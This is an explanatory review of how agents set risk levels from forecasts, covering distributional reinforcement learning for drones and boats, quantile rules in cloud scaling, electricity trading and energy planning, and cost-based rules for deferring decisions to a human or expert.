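Liu and colleagues tested the drone in 100 simulated environments at each of three obstacle densities. With 12 obstacles, the results were:

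| Setting | Success | Collision | Neither | Average flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
| Fixed α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| Fixed α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| ART-IQN | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s |

With a low fixed α, the drone avoided many collisions but often ran out of time before reaching the goal. ART-IQN had the most successes and the fewest collisions, but its 3-point lead in success rate over α = 0.25 could easily be due to chance, given 100 environments. With two obstacles, ART-IQN did no better than the fixed levels.

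They also flew a real drone 15 times with each of three settings. ART-IQN and fixed α = 0.1 both succeeded every time, and ART-IQN arrived 14–20% sooner on average. The risk-neutral setting failed in 5 of 15 flights. This is evidence that adapting α can save time, but they didn't fly the drone with the intermediate fixed levels that had done best in simulation. A January 2026 review, *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, repeats the finding that ART-IQN has higher success rates than static baselines.

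Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023), in *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, set the risk level α from a sensor reading instead of the spread. Their simulated boat crosses an area with obstacles and with whirlpools it cannot detect. When the nearest obstacle is within 10 metres, α is the distance divided by 10, so at 3 metres it is 0.3. Otherwise it is 1. In the hardest of their settings, the boat succeeded in 81% of 500 environments with this rule, compared with 76% at a fixed α of 1 and 78% at 0.75. A wide forecast in open water doesn't change α, so the rule is a useful comparison for ART-IQN.

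### The re-test

Zhang and colleagues later compared the two rules on both tasks, running each rule on an ordinary IQN and on their own variant, PAIQN, which they trained differently. They tested the boat on 150 layouts at each difficulty level and the indoor drone on 300. The table gives success rates in the hard marine setting and indoors. For the indoor task, they report only the best fixed level for each network.

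| Rule | Marine, IQN | Marine, PAIQN | Indoor, IQN | Indoor, PAIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 0.25 | 17.3% | 8.7% | – | – |
| Fixed α = 0.5 | 43.3% | 82.7% | 70.2% | – |
| Fixed α = 0.75 | 67.3% | 81.3% | – | – |
| Fixed α = 1 | 73.3% | 82.7% | – | 84.0% |
| Distance to obstacle | 74.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 75.7% |
| Tail variance (ART-IQN's rule) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 68.7% | 84.0% |
| Worst-case weights | – | 86.7% | – | 84.3% |

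On the ordinary network in the marine task, the spread-driven rule did far better than a fixed α of 0.25 but 8 points worse than ignoring risk. With 150 layouts, an 8-point gap could be chance, but the gap was 10.7 points on the other network. The rule therefore showed no benefit over ignoring risk in this task and probably did some harm.

Indoors, the rule did slightly worse than the best fixed level on one network and matched it on the other. That is a respectable result, because an operator can find the best fixed level only by trying several. The best level was 0.5 on one network and 1 on the other, so it may not carry over from one trained agent to the next.

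The rule's weaker results at sea may come from how it scales. Lin and colleagues' marine task gives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 50 for a collision, twice the drone's figures, so similar uncertainty would produce much larger swings in tail variance. The ordinary marine network had also trained only at α = 1, while the drone had trained at many levels. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either explanation separately.

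### A worst case over the quantile weights

Zhang and colleagues' own method drops the single number α. CVaR gives equal weight to every quantile below α and none to the rest. Their agent gives each of K = 64 quantiles its own weight and assumes the least favourable weights within a limit. An action's score is the smallest value of

w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + … + w_K Z_K,

where the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy

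the sum of w_k × log(K × w_k) ≤ ρ.

The second sum measures how far the weights depart from being equal. At ρ = 0 the weights must all be 1/K, so the score is the ordinary average. For a larger ρ, the worst weights are proportional to exp(−λ × Z_k), so low returns count more but high returns still count. A numerical search finds the λ at which the departure is exactly ρ. The calculation takes about 12 milliseconds per decision.

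Zhang and colleagues chose ρ on separate validation scenarios and then kept it fixed, at 0.005 for the boat and 0.0001 for the drone. These values are very small. For a small ρ the score is approximately

average − √(2ρ) × standard deviation,

so the boat subtracts about a tenth of a standard deviation and the drone about a seventieth. For a bell-shaped forecast, a tenth is roughly what CVaR subtracts at α = 0.95, while CVaR at α = 0.25 subtracts about 1.3 standard deviations. In the earlier example, the boat's new rule would score going straight at about 39 and turning at 32.5, and would go straight.

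The most successful rule in the re-test is therefore close to risk-neutral, and its one setting doesn't change with the forecast. A wider forecast still lowers an action's score, just as a wider demand forecast raises the best order at a fixed service level. Because no weight is negative, the exact score is also monotonic, meaning that an action whose outcomes are at least as good in every case never scores lower. A plain penalty on the standard deviation doesn't guarantee this.

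Most of PAIQN's advantage comes from its training, when the agent scores actions at each decision with randomly drawn weights, so its risk level changes within a single trip. The random part fades to about 1% of the weights after 500,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bias this part adds to the risk-neutral learning target disappears as the part fades.

With α fixed at 1, this training raised success in the hard marine task from 73.3% to 82.7%, and the worst-case score added another 4 points. Indoors, the worst-case score added only 0.3 points to the best fixed level's 84.0%. All of these results come from simulation, and Zhang and colleagues leave trials on physical robots to future work.

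### Adjusting the level during training

An agent that is still learning has a better reason to vary its caution. Early on it knows little and some of its mistakes may be serious, but as it learns, the same caution may stop it from finding better ways to act. The relevant uncertainty is epistemic, so methods for this stage need a measure other than the width of a single network's forecast.

Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, measure how unfamiliar a state is. Their method, ARA, uses two extra networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict its output in the states the agent visits. The prediction error u is small in familiar states and large in new ones. After dividing u by its running average, the agent sets

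α = exp(−u).

A typical error of 1 gives α = 0.37, an error of 2 gives 0.14, and α approaches 1 as a state becomes familiar. The agent applies α to its return forecast, but the spread of that forecast doesn't affect α. Instead of adjusting α, some driving systems switch to a simple safe policy in unfamiliar scenes.

In a simulated walking task with difficult ground, ARA's failure rate was a quarter of the risk-neutral agent's and as little as a seventh of the fixed-level agents'. However, agents with fixed levels of 0.5 and 0.75 earned more reward, so ARA gave up some reward for safety. On a four-legged robot whose weight and friction changed from episode to episode, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than that of every alternative. On a hopping robot, it only matched the best fixed level. These results are averages over five training runs.

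Schubert and colleagues also argue that no fixed level suits every condition. They trained an agent in a light south wind to cross a grid with lava, then tested different values of α in other winds. The failure rate was lowest at α = 0.1 in a north wind and at 0.9 in an east wind. But they ran only 100 episodes per level, and the failure rates ranged from 22% to 33% in the north wind and from 34% to 49% in the east wind. Ten equally good levels would show ranges of about that size by chance, so this experiment is weak evidence that the best level depends on the wind. Their robot results are stronger evidence that it varies with conditions, since α = 0.25 did well on the four-legged robot and poorly on the hopping one.

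Caution can also perpetuate itself, because states that an agent avoids stay unfamiliar. When Schubert and colleagues held the four-legged robot's weight and friction constant, the less successful ARA runs were also the more cautious ones, and they attribute the difference to a lack of exploration. ARA removes the need to choose α but requires a formula for converting novelty into α, and the choice of formula affects learning. When they replaced exp(−u) with 1 − u or 1 − u², learning with changing weight and friction nearly stalled after 200,000 steps.

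Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DRL-ORA*, estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement. Their agent trains several networks from different starting points, ten for the drone task, and each network gives its own average return for every action. DRL-ORA then works as follows:

1. The agent treats the networks' estimates for an action as equally likely and scores the action by CVaR at the current α. Within each network it stays risk-neutral, so this α applies only to the disagreement.
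2. It acts, and updates the networks.
3. For each possible α between 0.1 and 1, it calculates how much the new estimates have changed the CVaR. This change is the loss for that α.
4. It adds up the losses for each α so far, subtracts a random number times α, and uses the α with the lowest total at the next step. This method is called follow-the-perturbed-leader. The random term stops the choice from depending entirely on past losses.

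Suppose five networks value an action at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and after an update at 35, 38, 40, 44 and 48. At α = 0.2 the score is the lowest estimate, which moves from 20 to 35, a loss of 15. At α = 1 the score is the average, which moves from 40 to 41, a loss of only 1, so this step favours α = 1. If only the top two estimates had moved, to 70 and 90, the loss would be 0 at α = 0.2 and 10 at α = 1, which favours the more cautious α = 0.2. The rule searches for the level at which the score changes least, so wide disagreement doesn't by itself lower α.

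Wu and colleagues prove that the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed α, chosen with hindsight, by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. This guarantee covers only the steadiness of the scores. Only experiments can show whether the drone crashes less or reaches its goal more often.

They tested several agents on Liu and colleagues' drone task, with 500 runs at each obstacle density. Each cell gives the success rate, then the collision rate.

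| Agent | 2 obstacles | 6 obstacles | 12 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 0.5 | 88%, 5% | 70%, 15% | 48%, 32% |
| Risk-neutral (α = 1) | 88%, 4% | 74%, 10% | 52%, 25% |
| ART | 84%, 9% | 73%, 15% | 54%, 25% |
| TOP | 90%, 1% | 78%, 5% | 60%, 26% |
| DRL-ORA with CVaR | 92%, 6% | 81%, 13% | 64%, 28% |
| DRL-ORA with a quantile | 94%, 6% | 75%, 16% | 52%, 23% |

With 12 obstacles, DRL-ORA's success rate was 12 percentage points higher than the risk-neutral agent's, a gap far larger than chance in the test runs would explain. The gain came from a drop in runs that ended in neither success nor a collision, from 23% to 8%. DRL-ORA also collided slightly more often at every obstacle density. An operator who mainly wants the drone to arrive would therefore prefer DRL-ORA, unlike one who mainly wants to avoid crashes.

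ART performed about as well as the risk-neutral agent. TOP came closer to DRL-ORA, although it doesn't use the spread to choose its risk level. It tries levels from a short list and favours those that were followed by a rise in reward per episode. With six obstacles, TOP had fewer collisions than DRL-ORA (5% against 13%). When Wu and colleagues replaced CVaR with a quantile, DRL-ORA lost its advantage at the highest density, so adapting α was not enough on its own.

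The knapsack task, in which an agent packs items of known value with no randomness, is a cleaner test of DRL-ORA's adaptation. A version with α held at 1 for the disagreement between networks learned more slowly in the early episodes than the full version, which adapts α.

### How caution should relax as data accumulate

An agent's caution can fade even when its risk level is fixed. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) studies an agent that keeps a probability distribution over how its environment works. An action has an average future value in each possible environment, and the agent scores the action by the α-quantile of these averages. The choice of α therefore determines how the agent treats uncertainty about which environment it is in, but not how it treats randomness within that environment.

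They prove that when the agent has plenty of data, a fixed α changes this value by about

z × σ / √n

on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the value of the next state, n is the number of times the agent has tried the action there, and z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.1, z is −1.28. If σ is 10, the penalty is about 2.6 after 25 tries and 0.64 after 400. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern: the average penalty grows with risk aversion and shrinks as data arrive. Danger that comes from chance, such as strong currents in a narrow gap, doesn't fade this way.

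Song and colleagues go further and raise α as learning proceeds. In the k-th stretch of learning, the level for a given state and action is

α = 1 − δ × (its visits / average visits) × ln(2k) / √k,

or a chosen minimum if that is higher. With δ = 1, a minimum of 0.1 and average visits, α is 0.1 in the fourth stretch, 0.47 in the hundredth and 0.90 in the ten-thousandth. Above 0.5 the agent is optimistic: it overvalues what it doesn't know, which encourages it to explore.

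An action with half the average number of visits has an α of 0.73 in the hundredth stretch, so their agent is bolder with unfamiliar actions. ARA is more cautious in unfamiliar states. Which is better depends on how much harm a mistake does during learning compared with how much the agent could learn from it, and a measure of uncertainty captures neither. In Wu and colleagues' pole-balancing task, the best hand-set schedule made the agent cautious, then bold, then cautious again. On the drone and knapsack tasks, their automatic method instead made the agent bold at first and more cautious when the networks disagreed widely.

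### Why strong caution can lead to more collisions

Lowering α doesn't always make an agent safer. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 12 obstacles, going from α = 1 to 0.5 cut collisions from 41% to 28%. In Wu and colleagues' version of the task, collisions rose from 25% to 32% with the same change. The two versions differ in details such as how close the drone must get to the goal, but neither paper explains the reversal. At sea, Zhang and colleagues' PAIQN agent "collided" in 18.0% of hard runs at α = 1 and 90.7% at α = 0.25.

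Part of the marine result arises because Zhang and colleagues count leaving the test area as a collision. Lin and colleagues recorded exits separately, and in their hardest setting the boat left the area in 29% of runs at α = 0.25 and in 3% at α = 1. So at most 11% of runs could have ended in a real collision at α = 0.25, and at most 21% at α = 1. Lin and colleagues conclude that the cautious boat moves far away to avoid any risk.

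The set-up suggests a reason for this behaviour. Training episodes ended when the agent collided, reached the goal or took too many steps. The boundary existed only in the tests, so the return forecasts included no penalty for crossing it. A low α gives more weight to bad outcomes in the forecast, but it can push an agent towards bad outcomes that the forecast leaves out.

Exits may not explain everything. At α = 0.25, Lin and colleagues' boat succeeded in 60% of hard runs, against 17.3% in the re-test, although the two studies had similar results at α = 1. In the easy setting of the re-test, the ordinary network's successful trips took 83 seconds on average at α = 0.25 and 35 seconds at α = 1. This suggests that the cautious boat wandered, which could also raise the number of real collisions. If a direct course carries a 1% risk of collision per second, the total risk over 35 seconds is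 about 30%. At half that risk per second, an 83-second course has a total risk of about 34%. Neither study measured risk per second, so this mechanism is only a possibility.

Zhang and colleagues blame the low level itself, because at α = 0.25 the agent ignores three quarters of its forecast. Their results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. In the hard setting, training with varied weights raised success at α = 0.5 from 43.3% to 82.7%, which suggests that lack of practice was much of the problem at that level. The same training brought no improvement at α = 0.25. The lowest quantiles may also be the least accurate, since they describe rare outcomes that the network has seldom seen. Neither paper checks this by comparing the predicted lower quantiles with the returns that followed.

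## What do trading, scheduling and capacity systems show about choosing a quantile?

Most systems that trade electricity, schedule jobs or reserve computer capacity use one fixed quantile level. When the level does change, it is usually for a reason other than the width of the forecast. These systems are easier to learn from than drones and boats because their outcomes are numbers, arrive within hours or days and have fairly well-known costs. Designers mainly choose the level based on the owner's preference, a search on past data, a limit on one kind of error, or how far ahead the decision lies.

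### The owner's preference

The owner of a large cloud application pays for idle servers, but the application slows down if it has too few. Flunkert, Rebjock and colleagues (2020), in *A simple and effective predictive resource scaling heuristic for large-scale cloud applications*, describe a rule for this problem at Amazon. The system forecasts how many servers the application will need in each five-minute step over the next two days, and plans for a chosen quantile of that forecast. This is the newsvendor rule, with the quantile set by how bad the owner thinks a shortage would be. A higher quantile is more cautious because it provides more servers.

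New servers take between a few minutes and half an hour to arrive, and the provider can add only a limited number at once, so the rule works backwards from future peaks. Suppose the chosen quantile is 100, 110, 160 and 200 servers over four steps, and the provider can add at most 30 per step. To have 200 servers in the last step, the application needs 170 in the third, 140 in the second and 110 in the first. The system then sends each request earlier, by the average delay. It holds more than the chosen quantile before a peak because deliveries are slow, and would do so even if the forecast were very narrow.

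Flunkert and colleagues simulated the rule on six hours of data from 1,000 of Amazon's server groups. Its median cost was higher than that of keeping the largest capacity needed over the past day or week, but its extreme losses were smaller. By 2020, similar rules were scaling more than 40,000 of Amazon's internal groups. The tests compared ways of scaling at a given level, so they can't show whether changing the level with the forecast would do better.

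*Adaptive Two-Stage Cloud Resource Scaling via Hierarchical Multi-Indicator Forecasting and Bayesian Decision-Making* (2024) describes a later method whose caution varies from case to case. The method picks the capacity with the lowest expected cost over the whole forecast. It reduces the penalty for spare capacity when the mean predicted response time nears the limit promised to customers, regardless of how wide the forecast is.

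An owner can also set a limit in money instead of a quantile level. *Risk-aware stochastic scheduling of multi-market energy storage systems* (Patrón, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the operator of a battery or hydrogen store cap the CVaR of its costs, and the system looks for the best expected result under that cap. The cap affects the schedule only when the worst forecast outcomes are costly enough to reach it.

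### A search on past data

Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, tested a quantile rule for a battery that buys electricity in one hour and sells it later the same day. The day before, the system takes these steps:

1. It forecasts the next day's 24 hourly prices and adds the forecast errors of past days, which gives a set of possible price curves.
2. For every possible pair of buying and selling hours, it calculates the profit under each curve.
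3. It picks the pair with the highest median profit.
4. It abstains if the q-quantile of that profit is below zero, which means that the forecast chance of a loss is at least q.

This is the fixed-level VaR rule with q in place of α, so a smaller q means more caution. Weron and Maciejowska tried levels from 0.1 to 0.9 on German and Spanish prices from 2022 to 2024. Without trading costs, the battery could make money almost every day and the level hardly mattered. With a cost of €40 per megawatt-hour, profit peaked at levels of 0.3 to 0.4. The table shows the results at this cost for a one-megawatt-hour battery. The last column gives the 5% quantile of daily profit on the days when the battery traded.

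| Market and rule | Days traded | Share of perfect-foresight profit | 5% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, always trade | 100% | 80.4% | −€27.90 |
| Germany, abstain if the point forecast is negative | 91.9% | 83.0% | −€21.77 |
| Germany, q = 0.3 | 81.2% | 85.5% | −€13.82 |
| Spain, always trade | 100% | 40.2% | −€36.41 |
| Spain, abstain if the point forecast is negative | 74.7% | 61.4% | −€27.88 |
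| Spain, q = 0.4 | 62.9% | 67.0% | −€21.42 |

Over the three years, the quantile rule earned about €1,600 more than the point-forecast rule in Germany and €1,400 more in Spain, and its bad days were milder. But Weron and Maciejowska picked the best of nine quantile levels using the same three years, which overstates the quantile rule's advantage. The quantile rows also use their best forecasting method, so some of the gain comes from better forecasts. Their simplest method, which builds its price curves around the same price model as the point-forecast rule, gained only 0.7 percentage points in Germany and 2.6 in Spain. Four of their seven methods did worse than the point-forecast rule in Germany, even at their best levels.

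It's not obvious why the best level should be below 0.5. The forecast profit already includes the trading cost, so the cost lowers the whole forecast without making a €10 loss any worse relative to a €10 gain. If the forecasts were right and roughly symmetric, a trader who wanted the highest total profit would trade whenever the median was positive. The third step may explain the lower level. Picking the best-looking of 276 pairs of hours favours pairs whose forecasts happen to be too optimistic, and a lower q would offset that. Weron and Maciejowska don't test this. If this explanation is right, the search corrected a flaw in the forecasts and did not show how much risk a trader should take.

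The same quantile level was used every day, so a wider forecast reduced trading only by lowering the q-quantile. Under another popular rule, a wider forecast increases trading. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, analyse traders who set price limits from the forecast for each hour. Suppose a trader will buy at any price up to the 80% quantile for one hour and sell at any price above the 20% quantile for another, and trades only if both orders go through. If the forecasts are right and the two prices are independent, the trader trades on 64% of days. If the prices are also normally distributed and the forecasts are twice as wide as they should be, this rises to about 91%, because the buy limit is higher and the sell limit is lower.

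Hirsch and Ziel show that trading on such exaggerated forecasts can earn more than trading on correct ones, for example when the gap between the two prices is so large that nearly every trade makes money. Trading profit is therefore weak evidence that a forecast has the right width.

### A budget for one kind of error

A network that overestimates its future speed admits too many users and has to drop some, while underestimating only wastes capacity. In *Risk-Aware Safe Throughput Forecasting for Starlink Networks*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore allow forecasts of a satellite connection's speed to be too high at most 35% of the time, and look for the largest quantile level that stays within that limit.

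1. They train one model to forecast the 15% quantile and another to forecast the 40% quantile, and count how often each overestimates on data set aside for calibration.
2. If the lower level meets the budget and the higher one doesn't, they train a model at the midpoint and keep the half of the interval that contains the boundary. They repeat this until the interval is narrower than 0.05.
3. They train models at five evenly spaced levels across that interval and choose the most accurate one that meets the budget.

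For one of the three sites, the search tried 0.275, 0.338 and 0.306 before reaching 0.314. The final values for the other two sites were 0.306 and 0.244.

Xie and colleagues take these differences as evidence that the level should depend on the data, but the levels differ mainly because the forecasts were wrong by different amounts. The tolerance for error was 35% at every site, so a level of 0.35 would have met it exactly if the forecasts had been calibrated. At the site with a level of 0.244, speeds fell below the forecast 24.4% quantile about 35% of the time.

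The search sets one quantile level per site and uses it for every forecast there. Xie and colleagues compared this method with ordinary point forecasts multiplied by a factor, such as 0.92, chosen to meet the same budget. The quantile method overestimated by an average of 11.7 megabits per second, counting underestimates as zero, while the scaled forecasts overestimated by 12.4 to 13.4. In a simulation of admitting users, the quantile method dropped 6.8% fewer sessions. They did not compare it with a single level for all three sites or with a level that changed with the spread.

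When speeds were in the lowest tenth, every method overestimated more often than it did overall. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because selecting cases in which the speed turned out low also selects cases in which the forecast turned out too high. The increase alone therefore doesn't show a failure of conditional coverage.

### The time horizon

A plan for the next hour usually has to be carried out, but a plan for tomorrow can still change. Nicklaus, Brass and Schubert (2025) based caution on this difference in *Chance constrained optimization of energy intensive production as beneficial power units*. They simulated a foundry and a town of 10,000 households that share wind power, storage and a grid connection. The system makes a new 24-hour plan every hour.

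Their setting is a confidence level, for which higher means more caution. At 0.9, the system plans to use only as much wind power as it expects to have with 90% probability, which is the 10% quantile. The level changes with the horizon according to

level = starting level × exp(−rate × hours ahead).

For example, a starting level of 0.95 and a rate of 0.03 give a level of 0.95 now, 0.66 for 12 hours ahead and 0.48 for 23 hours ahead. Nicklaus and colleagues searched for the starting level and rate with the lowest cost over one simulated year. The best pair gave levels above 0.9 in the near term and below 0.5 in the far term.

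This makes sense because a shortfall in the next hour forces the system to buy from the grid at once, while it can correct an optimistic plan for tomorrow many times. Forecasts tend to get wider further ahead, so a planner with this schedule would often be least cautious where its forecast is widest. The evidence is thin, though, because Nicklaus and colleagues chose a falling curve in advance to get this behaviour, tuned it on the same year they used to measure costs, and did not report how much it saved compared with a constant level.

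### Blending a forecast plan with a worst-case plan

The closest these fields come to setting caution from forecast width is a family of algorithms that combine two plans. One plan follows the forecast, and the other ignores it and limits the damage in the worst case. Researchers judge the combination by its cost divided by the lowest cost possible with hindsight. Consistency is the worst such ratio when the forecast is right, and robustness is the worst ratio however wrong the forecast is. Lower is better for both, but improving one usually worsens the other. *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that earlier algorithms left users to choose the balance because a point forecast came with no information about its quality.

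Sun and colleagues use the forecast's stated coverage to set the balance. If the outcome falls inside the forecast range with probability at least 1 − δ, they minimise

(1 − δ) × consistency + δ × robustness,

where consistency now covers every outcome in the range.

Suppose a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $10, and the forecast is a season of 20 to 30 days. Buying on the first day is ideal if the forecast is right, but costs ten times the minimum if the season ends after one day. Renting for nine days and buying on the tenth never costs more than 1.9 times the minimum. If the stated coverage of the range is 99%, the formula gives day 1 as the day to buy. At 90% it gives day 3, and at 80% day 5. A range of 20 to 200 days would give the same answers, because buying is right throughout both ranges. The skier's caution depends on how reliable the range is and whether the best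 choice changes within it.

Johnson, Lechowicz and Hajiesmaili (2025), in *Signal-Aware Workload Shifting Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictors*, turn the second of these into a number. Their system must finish a computing job or charge a car before a deadline, at the lowest electricity cost or carbon emissions. It has a point forecast and a range for every hour. The forecast plan is the best schedule if the point forecasts are right. The worst-case plan uses no forecast. It does part of the job whenever the current price is below a limit, and the limit falls as more of the job gets done.

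The decision uncertainty score measures how far the best schedule could move within the ranges. For any sequence of prices inside them, the system works out the best schedule and adds up, over all hours, how much it differs from the forecast plan. The score is the largest total it can find. It lies between 0, when the best schedule never changes, and 2, when the whole job could move to other hours. The system then does this much of the job in each hour:

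(1 − score/2) × amount in the forecast plan + (score/2) × amount in the worst-case plan.

Suppose a job can run in either of two hours, and switching the machine on and off costs nothing. If the price ranges are $20–40 for the first hour and $60–100 for the second, the first hour is always cheaper, so the score is 0 and the system follows the forecast. If the ranges are $45–55 and $48–58, either hour could be cheaper. The score is then 2 and the system ignores the forecast, although both ranges are narrower than in the first case.

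This is a better guide than raw width, but it measures how much the plan could change, not how much money is at stake. In the second case, the wrong hour would cost at most $13 extra. Ranges of $5–95 and $8–98 would have the same score of 2, but the wrong hour could cost up to $93 extra.

Johnson and colleagues prove guarantees for three situations. The table applies their formulas to prices that vary at most tenfold, with no switching costs. Each entry is the highest possible ratio of the system's cost to the lowest cost achievable in hindsight.

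| Score | Point forecasts exactly right | Prices inside the ranges | Any prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Narrow but wrong ranges remove the protection. With a score of 0, the cost could be ten times the minimum. The middle row shows that a half-and-half blend has a weaker guarantee (4.0) than the worst-case plan alone (2.6), even when every price stays inside its range. These figures are upper limits, so typical costs may be much lower.

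They tested the method on 1,000 randomly chosen jobs, using carbon data from three US grids and electricity prices from New York. The system calculated the score once per job, so the blend varied between jobs but did not change during a job.

| Weight on the forecast plan | Average cost ratio | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the score | 1.074 | 1.311 |
| Always 0.5 | 1.189 | 1.704 |
| Best fixed weight, chosen in hindsight | 1.024 | 1.191 |
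| Always 0 (no forecast) | 1.364 | 2.440 |

The score clearly beat a fixed weight of 0.5, mostly because of the New York prices. It did about 25% better on those and 2% better on the carbon data. It did not beat the best fixed weight. Johnson and colleagues chose that weight on the test jobs themselves, so an operator couldn't have known it beforehand, but its result shows that good performance didn't require changing the weight from job to job.

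The evidence for the score is stronger when conditions change. In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues widened the ranges and deliberately made the point forecasts misleading, but kept the fixed weight that had been best on the real data. The score-based blend did 1.3% better on average than that fixed weight. They did not test a fixed weight tuned on earlier data from the same market, which is the alternative most operators would have.

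## When does a wide forecast mean the agent should hand over the decision?

An agent should hand over a decision when it expects the other decision-maker to improve the result by enough to justify asking. A wide forecast means that the result of acting is uncertain, but the agent can't tell from it whether anyone else could do better. This condition for handing over extends an older rule for systems that may refuse to answer.

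### From refusing to deferring

C. K. Chow published the older rule in 1970 for systems that sort inputs into classes. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs c. If the system's best guess is right with probability q, guessing has an expected cost of 1 − q, so the system should refuse when

1 − q > c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two classes and c = 0.2. The system answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

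Chow's rule looks only at the system's own uncertainty, because every refusal costs the same. When a person takes over, the cost varies from case to case, since people make mistakes too. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) therefore writes the cost of deferring as the expert's error plus a fee. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for a cheap classifier that can call a more expensive one. It should defer when

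chance that the second is right − chance that the first is right > c.

If the second classifier is always right, this rule is the same as Chow's. Suppose the first classifier is right 70% of the time in cases like the current one, and c is again 0.2. Under Chow's rule, it refuses. Under the more general rule, it defers to a second classifier that is right 95% of the time, a gain of 25 points, but not to one that is right 80% of the time, a gain of 10.

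Mistakes often differ in how much harm they do. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states the rule for any loss: the agent should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several possible helpers and no fees, the agent should keep the decision unless the best helper is more likely to be right than the agent. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the agent also chooses what extra information to buy for the helper. It picks the combination of helper and information with the lowest expected loss plus fees. Suppose a clerk charges $10 and makes mistakes that cost an average of $100 per decision. A $30 credit report would reduce that average to $40. A specialist charges $70 and makes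 mistakes that cost an average of $20. The expected total is $110 for the clerk alone, $80 for the clerk with the report and $90 for the specialist, so the agent should ask the clerk and buy the report.

### One forecast, two helpers

Suppose an action gains $300 with probability 0.7 and loses $600 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth $30 on average and abstaining is worth $0. Asking a person costs $40.

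If the person can tell in advance which outcome will occur, they approve the action only when it will make money. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × $300 − $40 = $170. If the person can't tell, their best option is to approve every time, and deferring is worth $30 − $40 = −$10.

In both cases, the agent forecasts a 5% quantile of −$600 and a 95% quantile of $300, a spread of $900. Because the spread is the same, no threshold on it can make the agent defer to the first person but not the second.

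Most people fall in between. If a person recognises gains and losses equally reliably, with probability r, deferring is worth 390r − 220 dollars. This beats acting alone when r is above about 64%. Comparing how often the person and the agent are right is enough only when all mistakes cost the same. An agent that always acts is right 70% of the time, but a person with r = 68% is still worth asking. Deferring to them is worth $45, because they prevent about two thirds of the $600 losses.

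### When the forecast is enough to rule out asking

If the person can only approve or refuse the action, the forecast limits how much value they can add. For an agent that would otherwise act, the limit is the average loss a perfect adviser would prevent, which is 0.3 × $600 = $180 in the example. The table gives the limit for some bell-shaped forecasts.

| Average gain | Standard deviation | Most that asking can add |
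|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $40 |
| $100 | $100 | $8 |
| $100 | $400 | $115 |
| $400 | $400 | $33 |

For a given average, a wider forecast raises the limit. But the last forecast has a lower limit than the first, despite being four times as wide, because far fewer of its outcomes are losses. If asking costs $50, the agent can rule out asking for three of the four forecasts without knowing anything about the person. For the third forecast, it still needs to know how much the person can tell about the outcome. The limit doesn't apply if the person could also choose an action that the agent didn't consider, such as renegotiating the price.

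### Chance, ignorance and what the helper knows

Epistemic uncertainty is a better sign than total spread that handing over will help, because it comes from missing knowledge that someone else may have. When the uncertainty is mostly chance, handing over can fail to help, as Jitkrittum and colleagues show. They gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes, then trained a small and a larger image classifier on them. A rule that deferred to the larger classifier when the small one had low confidence tended to send it images from the randomly labelled classes. The larger classifier did just as badly on those, so the extra computation was wasted.

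But epistemic uncertainty is not a reliable sign that the agent should hand over the decision either, because the person may know no more than the agent. For example, the agent's models may disagree widely about a new supplier's reliability, but a manager who has never heard of the supplier can't settle the question.

The agent can also make the opposite error, because a person may have information that predicts what looks like chance to the agent. Suppose the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 come from 10,000 past orders that all looked alike to the agent. Its models all give these odds, and more records of the same kind wouldn't change them, so the agent finds almost no epistemic uncertainty. But a warehouse manager who can see whether the goods are damaged may know which orders will lose money.

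Like the width of the profitable forecast D earlier, disagreement between models does not affect the decision if they all lead to the same action.

Soen and colleagues say that an agent should defer when the possible answers are ambiguous in a way that favours the expert, not whenever they are ambiguous. Their method estimates how typical a case is of those the agent handles well and of those the expert handles well, and defers when the case is sufficiently more typical of the expert's. In their experiments, the method was competitive with others and coped better with corrupted data.

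### Learning where help pays

A threshold on the agent's own confidence often works well in practice. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that it is as good as the full rule if the cases with the lowest confidence are also the ones where the helper improves most on the agent. That condition holds, for example, when the helper is equally reliable on every case.

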